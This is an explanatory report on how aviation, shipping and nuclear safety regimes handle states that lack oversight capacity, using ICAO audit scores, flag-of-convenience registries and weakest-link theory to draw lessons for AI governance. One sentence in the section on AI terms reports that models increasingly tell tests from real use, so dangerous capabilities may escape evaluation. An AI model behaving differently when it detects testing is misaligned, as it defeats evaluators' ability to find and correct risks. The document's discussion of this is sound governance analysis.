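# Low-capacity states and global AI safety rules: what aviation, shipping and nuclear safeguards show

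## What makes a state a weak link in a safety regime?

Governments agree on international safety standards for aircraft, ships and enriched uranium through treaties and international agencies, but each government has to carry out those standards itself. It has to put them into its own law, hire people who can tell whether a company meets them, and stop companies that fall short. A low-capacity state lacks the laws, trained staff, money or equipment to do this, whatever its intentions.

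A state becomes a weak link when foreign actors can take advantage of its poor oversight and the harm reaches other states. A poor country with hardly any inspectors may endanger nobody abroad if it has no shipping register and no reactors. Rich countries can also be weak links, because their governments may want the business that lax rules bring in.

No higher authority can do a failing state's work for it. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett attributes this difficulty to sovereignty. He writes that no world government exists to enforce agreements among countries, so whatever they provide jointly depends on voluntary participation.

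### Three agencies that rely on national authorities

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets standards for international flying, including pilot licensing, aircraft certification, air traffic control and the languages that pilots and controllers must speak. National aviation authorities, rather than ICAO, license pilots and certify airlines. Other states generally accept their certificates, so a passenger on a foreign airline depends on inspectors in that airline's home country. ICAO audits and scores the national authorities.

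The member states of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, negotiate conventions on the construction, equipment and crewing of ships and on the pollution they cause. The IMO has no ship inspectors of its own. Enforcement falls first on the flag state, which is the state where the owner has chosen to register the ship. Many flag states hand the surveys to private companies.

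The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It comes closest of the three agencies to checking compliance itself, since its inspectors visit facilities, measure material and install seals and cameras. But the inspectors are checking a declaration that the state draws up from its own accounts of its nuclear material, so they have little to check against if those accounts are bad.

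Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of expert case studies on ICAO, the IAEA and similar bodies, divides such safety regimes into three layers: industry standards, domestic regulation and international governance. Without domestic regulation, nobody in a country has the job of applying the international standard.

### How contributions add up

Economists treat this kind of safety as a public good, meaning that nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. They traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what each member of a community contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways. Here, x₁, x₂, … xₙ are the contributions of n states, and X is the protection they all receive.

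- Under the sum rule, X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Barrett's example is the emission of greenhouse gases, where a tonne avoided counts the same wherever a country avoids it.
- Under the weakest-link rule, X = min(x₁, x₂, … xₙ). Disease eradication works this way, because a disease that survives in one country has not gone.
- Under the best-shot rule, X = max(x₁, x₂, … xₙ). American researchers developed the polio vaccines with American money, and the whole world could then use them.

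The way individual efforts combine affects how hard people try. Suppose two landowners each maintain one stretch of a sea wall. The flood comes over the lower stretch, so neither gains by building higher than the other, and neither can rely on the other's work instead of his own. Each matches his neighbour up to the height he would want for himself, so the wall ends up at the height that suits the less keen of the two. Hirshleifer (1985) described this equilibrium in a short correction to the original paper. He concluded that under-provision is milder under the weakest-link rule than when contributions are summed, and worse under best shot, where everyone can wait for somebody else. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this prediction on volunteers in a laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, and the results strongly confirmed it.

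Coordination is enough only if every country is able to do its part, as the eradication of smallpox shows. Once every other country had eliminated the disease, the last one had a strong reason to do the same, because it could then stop vaccinating. But Barrett (2007) notes in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* that some countries lacked the capacity to eliminate the disease, so success depended on help from the others. According to the figures in the Task Force chapter, about $98 million of international assistance secured benefits of roughly $1.35 billion a year, a benefit-cost ratio of 459 to 1. Even so, the money was hard to raise and the programme nearly failed.

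### Poor oversight, movement and harm that travels back

Most safety regimes do not follow the minimum rule as strictly as smallpox eradication did. If one country supervises its airlines badly, flights between other countries stay about as safe as before. Three conditions determine whether the bad supervision affects safety elsewhere.

For a state to be a weak link, its oversight must be poor enough to let through what other states would stop. Actors from elsewhere must also be able to take their business there, as a shipowner does by changing flags. Barrett describes the equivalent in pollution control, where a country that tightens its rules raises its industry's costs and shifts dirty production to countries that have not tightened theirs. Finally, the harm must reach other states. A ship certified by a careless flag state sails into other states' ports, and a microbe that becomes drug-resistant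 in a country with poor prescribing habits crosses borders with travellers. AI can meet this last condition. Microsoft gives the example of a system built in one country and misused in another to cause harm in a third, or in several at once through a cyberattack.

A weak state lets more violations through when violators can move to it. Suppose that ten states each face the same number of attempts to break a safety rule, such as sending unfit ships to sea. Nine states stop 99% of attempts and the tenth stops 40%. If no violators can move, 1% of attempts get through in each of the nine and 60% in the tenth, for an average of (9 × 1% + 60%) ÷ 10 = 6.9%. If all of them can move, they all go to the tenth state and 60% of attempts get through. If a fifth can move, the share is 0.8 × 6.9% + 0.2 × 60%, or about 17.5%.

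We can use the same arithmetic to compare the value of raising the weak state from 40% to 50% with that of raising all nine strong states from 99% to 99.9%.

| Who can move | Attempts that get through | With the weak state at 50% | With the nine at 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6.9% | 5.9% | 6.1% |
| A fifth | 17.5% | 14.7% | 16.9% |
| Everybody | 60% | 50% | 60% |

When nobody moves, the two repairs are worth nearly the same. When everybody moves, further effort by the strong states achieves nothing, and neither does repairing only one of two weak states. If two states each catch 40% and everybody moves, 60% get through. Raising one of them to 99% doesn't change that, because everyone uses the other.

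Movement shifts the outcome from depending on the sum of states' contributions toward depending on the smallest one. Hirshleifer allowed for cases in between with a formula that ranks contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight. Equal weights produce the sum, and putting all the weight on the smallest produces the weakest link. In the ten-state example, each state's record has a weight of 0.1 in the average when nobody moves. Once a fifth can move, the weak state's weight rises to 0.28 and each other state's falls to 0.08.

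The example is simplified. Real operators do not always know which state is laxest, and moving costs them money, so fewer attempts would reach the weak state than in the example. But an inspectorate that stops 40% of attempts when it has few to deal with would probably stop a smaller share when it had many.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the three rules to AI. It places the joint development of safety assessment standards under the sum rule, and breakthroughs in fields such as formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified) under best shot. It places basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every jurisdiction where anyone develops or deploys AI under weakest link, arguing that unsafe development in any one place could put everyone at risk. The analysis is conceptual and uses no data. It also discusses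 "regulatory flight", the movement of developers to places with lighter rules, under the sum rule. This seems out of place, since flight is what would give the laxest state its extra weight.

Tshilidzi Marwala, in United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, expects that some AI developers might move to states with weaker rules, but gives no example of one doing so. Blomquist and colleagues observe that most of the risk may originate in a handful of countries, and they worry that talk of a shared global good could dilute the responsibility of the leading developers and their governments. If the dangerous work stays in a few capable states, any weak link will be one of those states, and low capacity will not be the reason.

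### States that cannot and states that will not

From the outside, a state that cannot enforce a standard looks much like one that prefers not to. The Task Force chapter has an example of each. Poor countries with smallpox had strong reasons to get rid of it but lacked the means. The Chinese authorities knew about the SARS outbreak but kept it secret, and the disease spread around the world within weeks. They broke no treaty, because the International Health Regulations then required states to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever.

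In *On Compliance* (1993), the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments seldom set out to break a treaty. They attributed most apparent violations to ambiguous treaty language, some parties' lack of capacity to do what they promised, and the time needed for the social and economic changes a treaty calls for. They preferred to treat these causes as defences that can excuse a breach if the state acts in good faith.

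"On Compliance" acknowledges that nobody can verify the general level of compliance with treaties. It adopts a "general propensity" to comply as a working assumption that suits people who want to make treaties work better. It also cites a survey by the political scientist Robert Keohane, who found only forty theoretically interesting cases in two hundred years of American foreign relations in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply. That survey covers one country, and an unusually capable one. Several of the paper's examples of ambiguity also involve governments with plenty of capacity. American forces put opaque shelters over missile silos during building work, although the United States had undertaken not to use deliberate concealment against Soviet monitoring. Unclear rules can excuse an honest mistake, but they can also give latitude to a government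 that wants it.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom called this the managerial school because it treats non-compliance as a management problem. Its remedies are better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and openness about what each party is doing. It considers sanctions costly and holds that they work mainly against poor or politically weak countries.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was generally good but disputed the explanation. They give the example of a school board member who has cut music funding. She finds that orchestras in her district make as few mistakes at concerts as those in a rival district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste. She overlooks that her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Governments likewise choose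 which treaties to sign, and the paper argues that most treaties ask for little more than the parties would have done anyway. A government's compliance with such treaties therefore doesn't show whether it would comply with more demanding ones.

The depth of cooperation is the distance between what a treaty requires of a state and what the state would have done without it. Its effect can be seen in a model of two states that both start with tariffs of 100%. Each gains if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more in the short run by raising its own again while the other keeps to the agreement. The threat of a spell of high tariffs on both sides after any breach holds the agreement together. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs a threatened punishment of only two periods. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so deeper treaties need longer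 punishments, and even a permanent return to high tariffs cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19%. The exact figure depends on the model's assumptions, and the model does not measure how real governments behave. But the general result does not depend on the figure. The more a rule requires a state to give up, the more the state must stand to lose by ignoring it.

A treaty's depth also differs between its parties. A country with a competent aviation authority may have to change very little to satisfy ICAO, while a country without one has to build an institution. The managerial and enforcement diagnoses can therefore both be true of the same low-capacity state, which lacks the means to comply and is also tempted not to try because compliance would be so expensive. A government decides, within its budget, how many inspectors to employ, and one that earns fees from operators who dislike inspection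 has a reason to employ few.

The Montreal Protocol, the agreement to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, dealt with both problems at once. According to Barrett's Task Force chapter, rich countries feared that production would move to developing countries outside the treaty. Amendments in 1990 provided money to cover developing countries' agreed extra costs of complying, and countries that stayed out faced trade restrictions. The phase-out came to cover almost a hundred chemicals. Barrett also counts ozone among the relatively easy cases, so it shows that help and penalties can work together, but not that they would be enough for a harder problem.

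### Terms for AI

AI rules apply to models and their developers rather than to ships or aircraft. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from nominees of more than thirty countries and international bodies, defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can do many kinds of tasks. It focuses on risks at the frontier of that technology's capabilities. A frontier model is at or near the highest general capability available at the time, so an unchanged model can lose the label within months.

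Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written as a power of ten (10²⁵ is a one followed by twenty-five zeros). It appeals to rule-makers because a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until it exists. But it is an imperfect guide to a model's abilities. Bengio and colleagues find that improvements come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, some of which let a model use more computing power while it works on an answer.

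An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with enough hardware can run or modify it. Once a model is published, nobody has to relocate to escape the developer's home regulator, because people in strong and weak states alike can download it.

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and advises on their risks. Britain and the United States agreed in 2024 that their institutes (Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute) would cooperate on research, standards and testing. Testing has since become harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. If specialists in well-equipped institutes can miss these capabilities, a state without such specialists has little chance of finding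 them by itself.

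## How does aviation find the states that cannot oversee their airlines?

For decades, governments that accepted one another's airline certificates had little means of judging the inspectors behind them, because ICAO wrote standards without checking whether states applied them. In the mid-1990s ICAO began assessing states that volunteered, and in 1999 it made audits compulsory for all members through the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, attributes the change to a rise in accidents during the late 1980s and 1990s, which ICAO expected to worsen as traffic grew.

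The auditors examine governments rather than airlines or airports, so a low score means that the authority is weak, not necessarily that any particular airline is dangerous. The first audits covered personnel licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness. ICAO added air navigation services, aerodromes and accident investigation in 2005.

Publicity came later, when the heads of the world's civil aviation authorities agreed in March 2006 to raise public awareness of deficiencies, what states were doing about them and the costs. They hoped this would speed up compliance (Rosenkrans 2008, in the magazine *AeroSafety World*). Anyone can now look up a country's score in ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* and compare it with the world average.

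### How an audit works

ICAO divides safety oversight into eight critical elements. Five cover what a state has to set up: an aviation law, detailed operating regulations, an authority with enough money and staff, qualified technical personnel, and the guidance and equipment they need. The other three require the authority to license or certify pilots, airlines and others before they start work, keep inspecting them afterwards, and make sure they correct the problems its inspectors find. A state with an excellent law and well-trained inspectors may still let an airline keep skipping maintenance checks if nobody follows up the inspectors' reports.

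An audit and its aftermath go through six steps.

1. ICAO draws up a yearly plan, taking into account each state's earlier results, its amount of air traffic and its progress on old problems. The state answers a questionnaire about its aviation activities, and ICAO uses the answers to decide how many auditors to send and for how long.
2. The auditors work through a standard list of protocol questions. The edition in use from 2022 to 2024 had 790, each belonging to one critical element and one of eight audit areas. The auditors mark each question satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable.
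3. ICAO issues a finding for each question the state fails. It does so whenever it cannot obtain enough evidence of compliance, so an authority that inspects its airlines but keeps no records is likely to fail.
4. The state draws up a corrective action plan, which ICAO reviews.
5. Once the state reports progress, ICAO checks the evidence. For a new law or written procedure, experts can do this from ICAO's headquarters in Montreal. To check that inspections are taking place, ICAO sends a team on what it calls a coordinated validation mission. A finding closes only when the state has fixed every deficiency that the finding describes.
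6. Between audits, ICAO goes on collecting information from the state and from others in the industry. It launched this continuous monitoring in January 2013. If something looks wrong, it can send the state a mandatory information request, and a late or incomplete answer can itself lead to a finding.

At any of these stages, ICAO may find a problem too urgent for a corrective action plan. It declares a significant safety concern when a state lets the holder of a licence, certificate or other approval use it without meeting the minimum requirements, and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. For example, an authority might renew an airline's certificate although the airline has no approved maintenance arrangements. ICAO sends the technical details to all member states, which decide for themselves whether to act. ICAO cannot ground the airline, but other governments can keep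 it out, as the United States and the European Union do under their own schemes.

ICAO rarely issues significant safety concerns. Its *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025* lists one new concern that year, along with 15 audits, six validation missions and two mandatory information requests.

### Working out the score

The score that results from an audit is the state's effective implementation, or EI:

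EI = (number of satisfactory questions ÷ number of applicable questions) × 100

Suppose 90 of the 790 questions do not apply to a state, perhaps because it has no aircraft manufacturers. If the auditors mark 490 of the remaining 700 satisfactory, its EI is 490 ÷ 700 = 70%. If all 790 questions had applied, the same 490 satisfactory answers would have given 62%. Excluding the questions that do not apply means a small state does not score lower for lacking an industry to regulate.

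Every applicable question has the same weight. If our state clears 70 findings by writing missing procedures, its score rises to 560 ÷ 700 = 80%. Clearing 70 findings about inspections that never took place would raise the score by the same amount, but would cost far more and probably do more for passengers. ICAO therefore also calculates one EI for the last three critical elements alone and another for a set of priority questions that have a large effect on operational safety. A state that does badly on the priority questions has a higher risk of a significant safety concern.

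Nigeria's overall score has risen substantially from the 70.12% it received in an audit in August and September 2023. Its aviation authority looked for the causes of each deficiency and drew up corrective action plans, which ICAO approved. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports that more than 100 Nigerian inspectors trained in Italy and Dubai, and that others were learning on the job under an agreement with Rwanda's authority. Nigeria also signed an agreement with the regions that control neighbouring airspace and chose new software for licensing personnel. An ICAO team visited Abuja from 15 to 22 April 2026, and LogistAfrica's trade report *Nigeria* (2026) gives the resulting score as 91.45%.

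If 700 questions applied to Nigeria both times, it failed about 209 of them in 2023 and about 60 in 2026. It would have corrected 149 of the 209 failures, or 71%, in under three years.

This was a large improvement, but a validation mission checks whether a state has corrected deficiencies found earlier and does not repeat the full audit. The 91.45% therefore combines the questions Nigeria satisfied in 2023 with those it had corrected deficiencies on by April 2026, and the mission would probably have missed any practice that had lapsed in between. Some of the reforms were also very new. Nigeria planned to bring its licensing software into full operation in May, after the team had left.

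### Laws on paper and inspectors at work

Between 2014 and 2024 the average EI of 159 states rose from 62.47% to 68.67%. By 2024, 86 states had reached 75% or more, according to ICAO. The table gives the average for each critical element, which shows where the improvement came from. Its last two columns give the 2024 results for ICAO's two African regions.

| Critical element | World, 2014 | World, 2024 | Eastern and southern Africa, 2024 | Western and central Africa, 2024 |
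|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% | 73.5% | 82.6% |
| Operating regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% | 72.2% | 77.8% |
| Authority, money and staff | 60.8% | 72.6% | 65.7% | 71.2% |
| Qualified technical personnel | 48.5% | 63.2% | 59.8% | 61.0% |
| Guidance and equipment | 63.8% | 71.7% | 66.3% | 65.7% |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4% | 74.0% | 64.4% | 58.4% |
| Surveillance | 58.6% | 63.1% | 46.4% | 48.5% |
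| Resolution of safety issues | 55.1% | 57.1% | 37.6% | 35.7% |

Scores for the first five elements, which cover what a state sets up, rose by an average of 9.6 points, while scores for the three that cover what the authority does rose by 3.7. Resolution of safety issues, which had the lowest score of the eight in 2024, gained only two points in ten years.

Western and central Africa has the widest gap between law and practice. It scores 82.6% for aviation law, above the world average and only about two points below Europe and the North Atlantic, but 35.7% for resolving safety issues, against Europe's 70.5%. Both African regions gained about 13 or 14 points on surveillance over the decade, three times the world's improvement, from starting points near 34%. Over the same period, the scores of the region that covers North America, Central America and the Caribbean fell on five of the eight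 elements, including by more than seven points on resolving safety issues.

A government can adapt another country's regulations more easily than it can borrow its inspectors. ICAO found that 45% of states do not ensure that their aviation or accident investigation authorities can recruit and keep enough qualified technical staff. Airlines and some other government departments pay better. Thirty-five percent of states have no effective mechanism for giving each oversight authority enough money. A state may delegate some of the work to a regional safety oversight organization shared by several countries, but it remains responsible for the results and still needs its own staff who can understand the organization's findings.

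The same shortages affect airline supervision. About 45% of states have not finished setting up a surveillance programme that covers all their certified airlines. Roughly 40% have no working procedure for stepping up penalties, from fines to restrictions and suspension, when an airline fails to correct a problem in time.

Some of this is a lack of capacity, because an authority needs lawyers and experienced inspectors to suspend an airline and defend the decision. Some of it may be reluctance to punish a national carrier, which would lead to the same finding. ICAO's report notes that surveillance of air traffic controllers is harder where the regulator and the air navigation provider have the same management, which is a problem of conflicting interests as well as staffing.

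States also learn what the auditors ask. In air navigation, authorities often write technical guidance that mirrors ICAO's protocol questions, even though their inspectors need detailed checklists. That guidance might help the state satisfy an auditor who asks whether a document exists, but it leaves inspectors without a clear idea of what to verify, how to verify it, or what result to expect.

ICAO is trying to look beyond documents in its audits. *Insight* (2026), the audit programme's newsletter, describes training for more than 110 auditors ahead of new questions that came into use in August 2026. The questions concern safety management systems, which airlines and other companies use to identify and control their own risks. The training covered how to tell a process that exists only formally from one that people apply in a meaningful way.

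### Falling scores, old scores and missing scores

States do not always keep what they have gained. When ICAO compared successive results for states that it had audited more than once between 2014 and 2024, 50 results had risen, by an average of 20.76 points, and 39 had fallen, by an average of 15.34. We can combine these to get the average change:

(50 × 20.76 − 39 × 15.34) ÷ 89 = +4.94 points

ICAO concludes that states tend to improve with every new audit. The average supports that, but 44% of the 89 results went down, 21 of them by 15 points or more. A state's last score is therefore a rather uncertain guide to what auditors would find today.

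A state's score can fall even if its oversight has not got worse. ICAO revises its audit questions from time to time and recalculates the scores, which affects some states more than others. Two teams of auditors may also judge the same evidence differently. But a small authority can deteriorate quickly, even with good laws, if a few experienced inspectors leave for jobs with airlines.

Audits are too infrequent to catch such changes quickly. At the 2025 rate of 15 a year, ICAO would need about 13 years to audit all 193 member states. Its own staff cannot meet the demand, so it borrows experts from national authorities. At the end of 2024 it had 114 auditors available, 34 of them aged 60 or over. States also postponed ten audit activities in the three years to 2024 and another seven in 2025. Serkan Simitcioglu, who took charge of the audit programme in 2026, said in ICAO's newsletter that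 there was a clear need to explore time limits for old results, although ICAO had taken no decision.

The newsletter also reports that ICAO identified 2,862 findings in 2025 and closed 985. Audits open findings and validation missions mostly close them, so a year with more audits than missions will tend to add to the total. Still, states have a growing list of problems to deal with.

ICAO has never audited six states: Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu and Yemen. For Afghanistan and Iraq, it has audited only documents. At the end of 2010, 13 states were unaudited, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit that promotes aviation safety. The 187 states that ICAO has audited oversee 99% of international air traffic, so the six unaudited states matter little to most passengers. That could change if airlines could move their certificates to one of the six.

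### Whether the audits made flying safer

Far fewer fatal accidents happen now than when the audits began, although many more people fly. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement is due to the audits.

An ICAO chart compares the actual number of fatal accidents each year from 1975 to 2024 with a projection, which applies the lowest fatal accident rate recorded between 1975 and 1999 to each year's traffic. The gap between the two grows wide after 1999. ICAO credits the audit programme and other causes, including better technology and growing concern about safety.

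The comparison assumes that without audits the accident rate would never have improved on its best level before 1999. But aircraft, navigation equipment and pilot training would have kept improving anyway. Suppose these improvements cut the accident rate by 3% a year and the audits had no effect. After 25 years the rate would be 0.97²⁵, or 47% of its starting level, and a chart drawn this way would show 53% fewer accidents than projected. We therefore cannot tell from the chart whether the audits contributed a great deal or very little to ICAO's gap.

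A better test is to compare states with one another. According to an ICAO document quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, EI correlated with accident rates. Tyler Spence (2013) examined the link independently in a Purdue University master's thesis, *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation*, and found that states that complied more fully with ICAO standards had lower fatality rates. The result was statistically significant regardless of a state's wealth or the size of its commercial aviation. The work was later published in the *Journal of Air Transport Management* as *International standardization compliance in aviation* (Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues, 2015).

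Spence's finding about wealth is the most useful part because it makes it less likely that wealth alone explains the correlation. Rich countries tend to have newer aircraft and better-trained pilots as well as better-funded inspectors.

The thesis supports using EI as a warning sign about a state, but it does not establish that better oversight caused the lower fatality rates, let alone that the audits did. A government that takes safety seriously will probably both employ good inspectors and have careful airlines. To show that the audits work, researchers would have to follow states over time and find that accidents became rarer after their scores rose, and rarer than in similar states whose scores did not rise.

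Such a study is difficult because fatal accidents are rare. ICAO recorded four on scheduled commercial flights by larger aeroplanes in 2025, or 0.11 per million departures. At that rate, a state with 100,000 departures a year would have one about every 90 years on average. At ten times that rate, it would still have only one every nine years. Over any ten-year period, many badly supervised states will have no fatal accidents by luck, and a well-supervised state may have had one.

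Even the world totals vary sharply from year to year. Fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because a single crash killed 260 people. The average EI hardly changed, reaching 69% in 2025. Researchers can count all accidents (85 in 2025) rather than only fatal ones, but this count depends more on honest and complete reporting.

Weak states report the least about their accidents. Accident investigation has the lowest score of all ICAO's audit areas, at 56.1%, and fewer than a quarter of states have a comprehensive training programme for their investigators. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a dataset that combines accident records from many countries, cites an ICAO working paper reporting that only 57% of 269 commercial accidents between 2018 and 2023 had a published final report. The working paper attributes the gap to capacity shortfalls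 and uneven compliance with ICAO's investigation rules. Fatal airliner crashes are hard to hide, so counts of them should be fairly reliable, but records of lesser accidents and of causes will be thinnest in the countries where researchers most need them.

The widening safety gap between richer and poorer developing countries is another reason for caution. *Moving Up* (Arnold Barnett, 2013) compared fatality data for 2008 to 2012 across countries at different levels of development. The most advanced developing countries were becoming safer, while the least developed were falling behind the rest of the world. ICAO had been auditing countries in both groups for years. Perhaps the more advanced countries were better able to act on the findings, or perhaps economic growth was improving their airlines regardless. Either way, finding weaknesses had not been enough to help the poorest states catch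 up.

### Russia's leased aircraft

The audits look mainly for states whose oversight falls short. They don't show what happens when a competent state decides to break a rule, as Russia did in 2022 over aircraft registration.

Aircraft, like ships, have the nationality of the state that registers them, and that state is responsible for their airworthiness. Under Article 18 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO, an aircraft cannot be validly registered in two states at once. But a leased aircraft may be on one country's register while an airline in another country flies it. Article 83 bis lets the first country transfer its safety duties to the second. ICAO found that most states that have ratified this article either have not changed their laws to recognise the other country's certificates or have made agreements that fall short of the requirements. This leaves it unclear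 which authority should supervise the aircraft. The problem looks largely like a lack of capacity, since a government gains little from the confusion.

Russia's breach was deliberate. In early 2022 its airlines were leasing hundreds of airliners from foreign companies, and many of these aircraft were registered in Bermuda or Ireland. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Western sanctions cut off spare parts and required the leasing companies to end their contracts. In March, Bermuda's regulator suspended the airworthiness certificates of the Russian-operated aircraft on its register because it could no longer oversee them. Within days Russia passed a law that let its airlines put foreign-owned aircraft on the Russian register and keep flying them, although the original registrations remained in force.

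ICAO notified its members of a significant safety concern about Russia in June. This was the right tool because Russia's EI score would have barely changed. If 700 questions apply to a state and it newly fails three of them, its score falls by less than half a percentage point. Russia also did not need the training and advice that might help a low-capacity state. It had an aviation authority, it designed and built airliners, and it had broken the rule by passing a law.

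The warning left other governments free to refuse the aircraft, and the owners could try to recover any that flew to a country willing to seize them. Russian airlines therefore had good reason to keep them on domestic routes and routes to a few friendly countries, where refusal and seizure were both unlikely. In October 2022 the ICAO Assembly did not re-elect Russia to the organisation's governing Council, but Russian airlines kept flying the aircraft.

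## How did shipping come to have flags that check very little?

An airline normally gets its certificate from the country where it is based, but a shipowner can choose almost any flag. A Greek company can register a tanker in Liberia, hire a Filipino crew and never send the ship to a Liberian port. If Liberia's register requires an expensive repair, the company can pay for it or look for another flag.

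### What a flag state has to do

Article 94 of the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea requires each flag state to exercise effective control over its ships. The state must make sure that they are soundly built and equipped, that qualified surveyors examine them and that their officers are competent. It must also hold an inquiry after a serious accident on the high seas. Other governments usually cannot do this work instead, because only the flag state normally has jurisdiction over a ship on the high seas.

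Article 91 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets each state set its own conditions for registering ships but requires a "genuine link" between the state and the ship. The convention does not define this link. A 1986 UN convention would have defined it by requiring the flag state's nationals to have a share in either the ownership or the crewing of its ships, but too few governments ratified it for it to take effect.

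In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea narrowly interpreted the requirement of a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state. Guinea had arrested the *Saiga*, a tanker under the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and argued that no such link existed. The judges held that the requirement is meant to make flag states carry out their duties better, and that other states cannot use it to challenge a registration. A state can therefore register a ship that has no previous connection with it, and the registration remains valid even if the state then neglects the ship.

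The safety conventions also give flag states discretion. Many provisions require something "to the satisfaction of the Administration", meaning the flag state's own maritime authority, so a careless authority can accept less than a strict one would. In July 2026 an IMO sub-committee set up a group to list these provisions and write guidance on them, according to IRClass' *IMO Sub-Committee on Implementation of IMO Instruments* (2026), a summary by an Indian ship survey company.

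### How open registries grew

Shipowners were choosing flags to escape their own governments' rules long before 1982. American owners registered passenger ships in Panama in the 1920s so they could keep serving alcohol during Prohibition, according to *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI. Before the United States entered the Second World War, American ships used the Panamanian flag to supply European allies, because the Neutrality Act barred American-flagged ships from the war zone.

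An open registry accepts ships whose owners have little or no tie to the state. Owners like the lower labour costs and simpler paperwork, and the state earns fees from ships that don't need its ports. These registries have grown to hold more than half of the world's merchant tonnage. *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*, from the German shipping research institute ISL, puts the combined capacity of the ten largest at 1.30 billion deadweight tons, a measure of how much weight ships can carry. Liberia alone has about 5,400 ships, which make up 18.1% of the world total by tonnage.

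At the start of 2026, owners in Greece, China and Japan had the largest fleets, but Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands had the largest registers, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026). ISL counted only 789 ships under the Greek flag.

In the ten-state example, this movement between states gives a lax state extra weight. However, the big open registries are not the lax ones. The International Chamber of Shipping, a shipowners' association, rates flag states on 19 criteria, including port inspection results and the conventions they have ratified. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that each of the ten largest flag states had at most one negative mark. Five of the ten are open registries: the Bahamas, Liberia, Malta, the Marshall Islands and Panama. The Chamber's members use these flags, so it is hardly disinterested,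 but port inspectors produce some of the data.

Registers lose business by being strict. Panama has removed more than 650 ships since 2019 after pressure from other governments, and has said it will no longer accept tankers and bulk carriers more than 15 years old. The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* reports that Panama lost about 5% of its gross tonnage while it tightened its screening and inspections. It still has about 15% of the market, and it returned to the white list of the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, a group of mainly European port authorities that ranks flags by ship inspection results.

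Becoming stricter was probably worthwhile for Panama, because the Paris group inspects ships from badly ranked flags more often and many of Panama's customers use the group's ports. A register whose ships avoid those ports has much less to gain from being strict.

### Private surveyors and private registers

No small government has enough staff to examine thousands of ships around the world. Most flag states, including large ones, therefore delegate surveys to recognized organizations. Nearly all of these are classification societies, private bodies that write technical rules for hulls and machinery and check whether ships meet them. A society's surveyor examines a ship in whatever port it has reached and issues the safety certificates in the flag state's name.

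Delegating surveys to classification societies gives a poor state access to engineers it could not hire itself. It also creates a conflict of interest, since the shipowner pays for the survey and can move to another society if the surveyor is too demanding. The flag state remains legally responsible, so it needs at least a few people who can choose good societies, check a sample of their work and withdraw their authority if necessary.

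Some states also delegate the register itself. A private American company, IRI, runs the register of the Marshall Islands, a country of about 40,000 people. It is the world's third-largest register, with almost 200 million gross tons, a measure of ships' size. The register has a clean record in the Chamber's table and recently received recognition from the US Coast Guard, which inspects foreign ships in American ports.

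Gabon has far more people than the Marshall Islands and also has a foreign company run its register, Intershipping Services, based in the United Arab Emirates. When Liberia struck off tankers belonging to Sovcomflot, Russia's state shipping company, Gabon quickly registered them. Britain and the European Union imposed sanctions on Intershipping Services in July 2025 for helping Russia sell its oil and gas. Comoros, which also has more people than the Marshall Islands, has spent years on the Paris group's black list, and RUSI names it among the smaller registries that have taken on the same business.

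Neither a state's size nor its use of a private company explains these differences. Delegation can make up for a lack of inspectors if somebody supervises the company and the company has a reason to care about its reputation. The supervisor may not have to be the flag state. We do not know how closely the Marshall Islands government checks on IRI, but port inspectors, insurers, and the banks that finance new ships also watch IRI's fleet, and IRI would lose customers if ports began detaining its ships. Gabon's contractor had less to lose because it was serving owners whom many of those insurers and banks already refused.

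### How IMO audits a government

In 2006 IMO began auditing governments that volunteered, and in 2016 it made the audits compulsory. The auditors follow the IMO Instruments Implementation Code (III Code), which covers a state's duties regarding ships on its register, foreign ships in its ports and shipping off its coast. They check whether the state has put the conventions it has joined into national law and whether it enforces them. They also look at how it investigates accidents and how it selects and monitors its recognized organizations.

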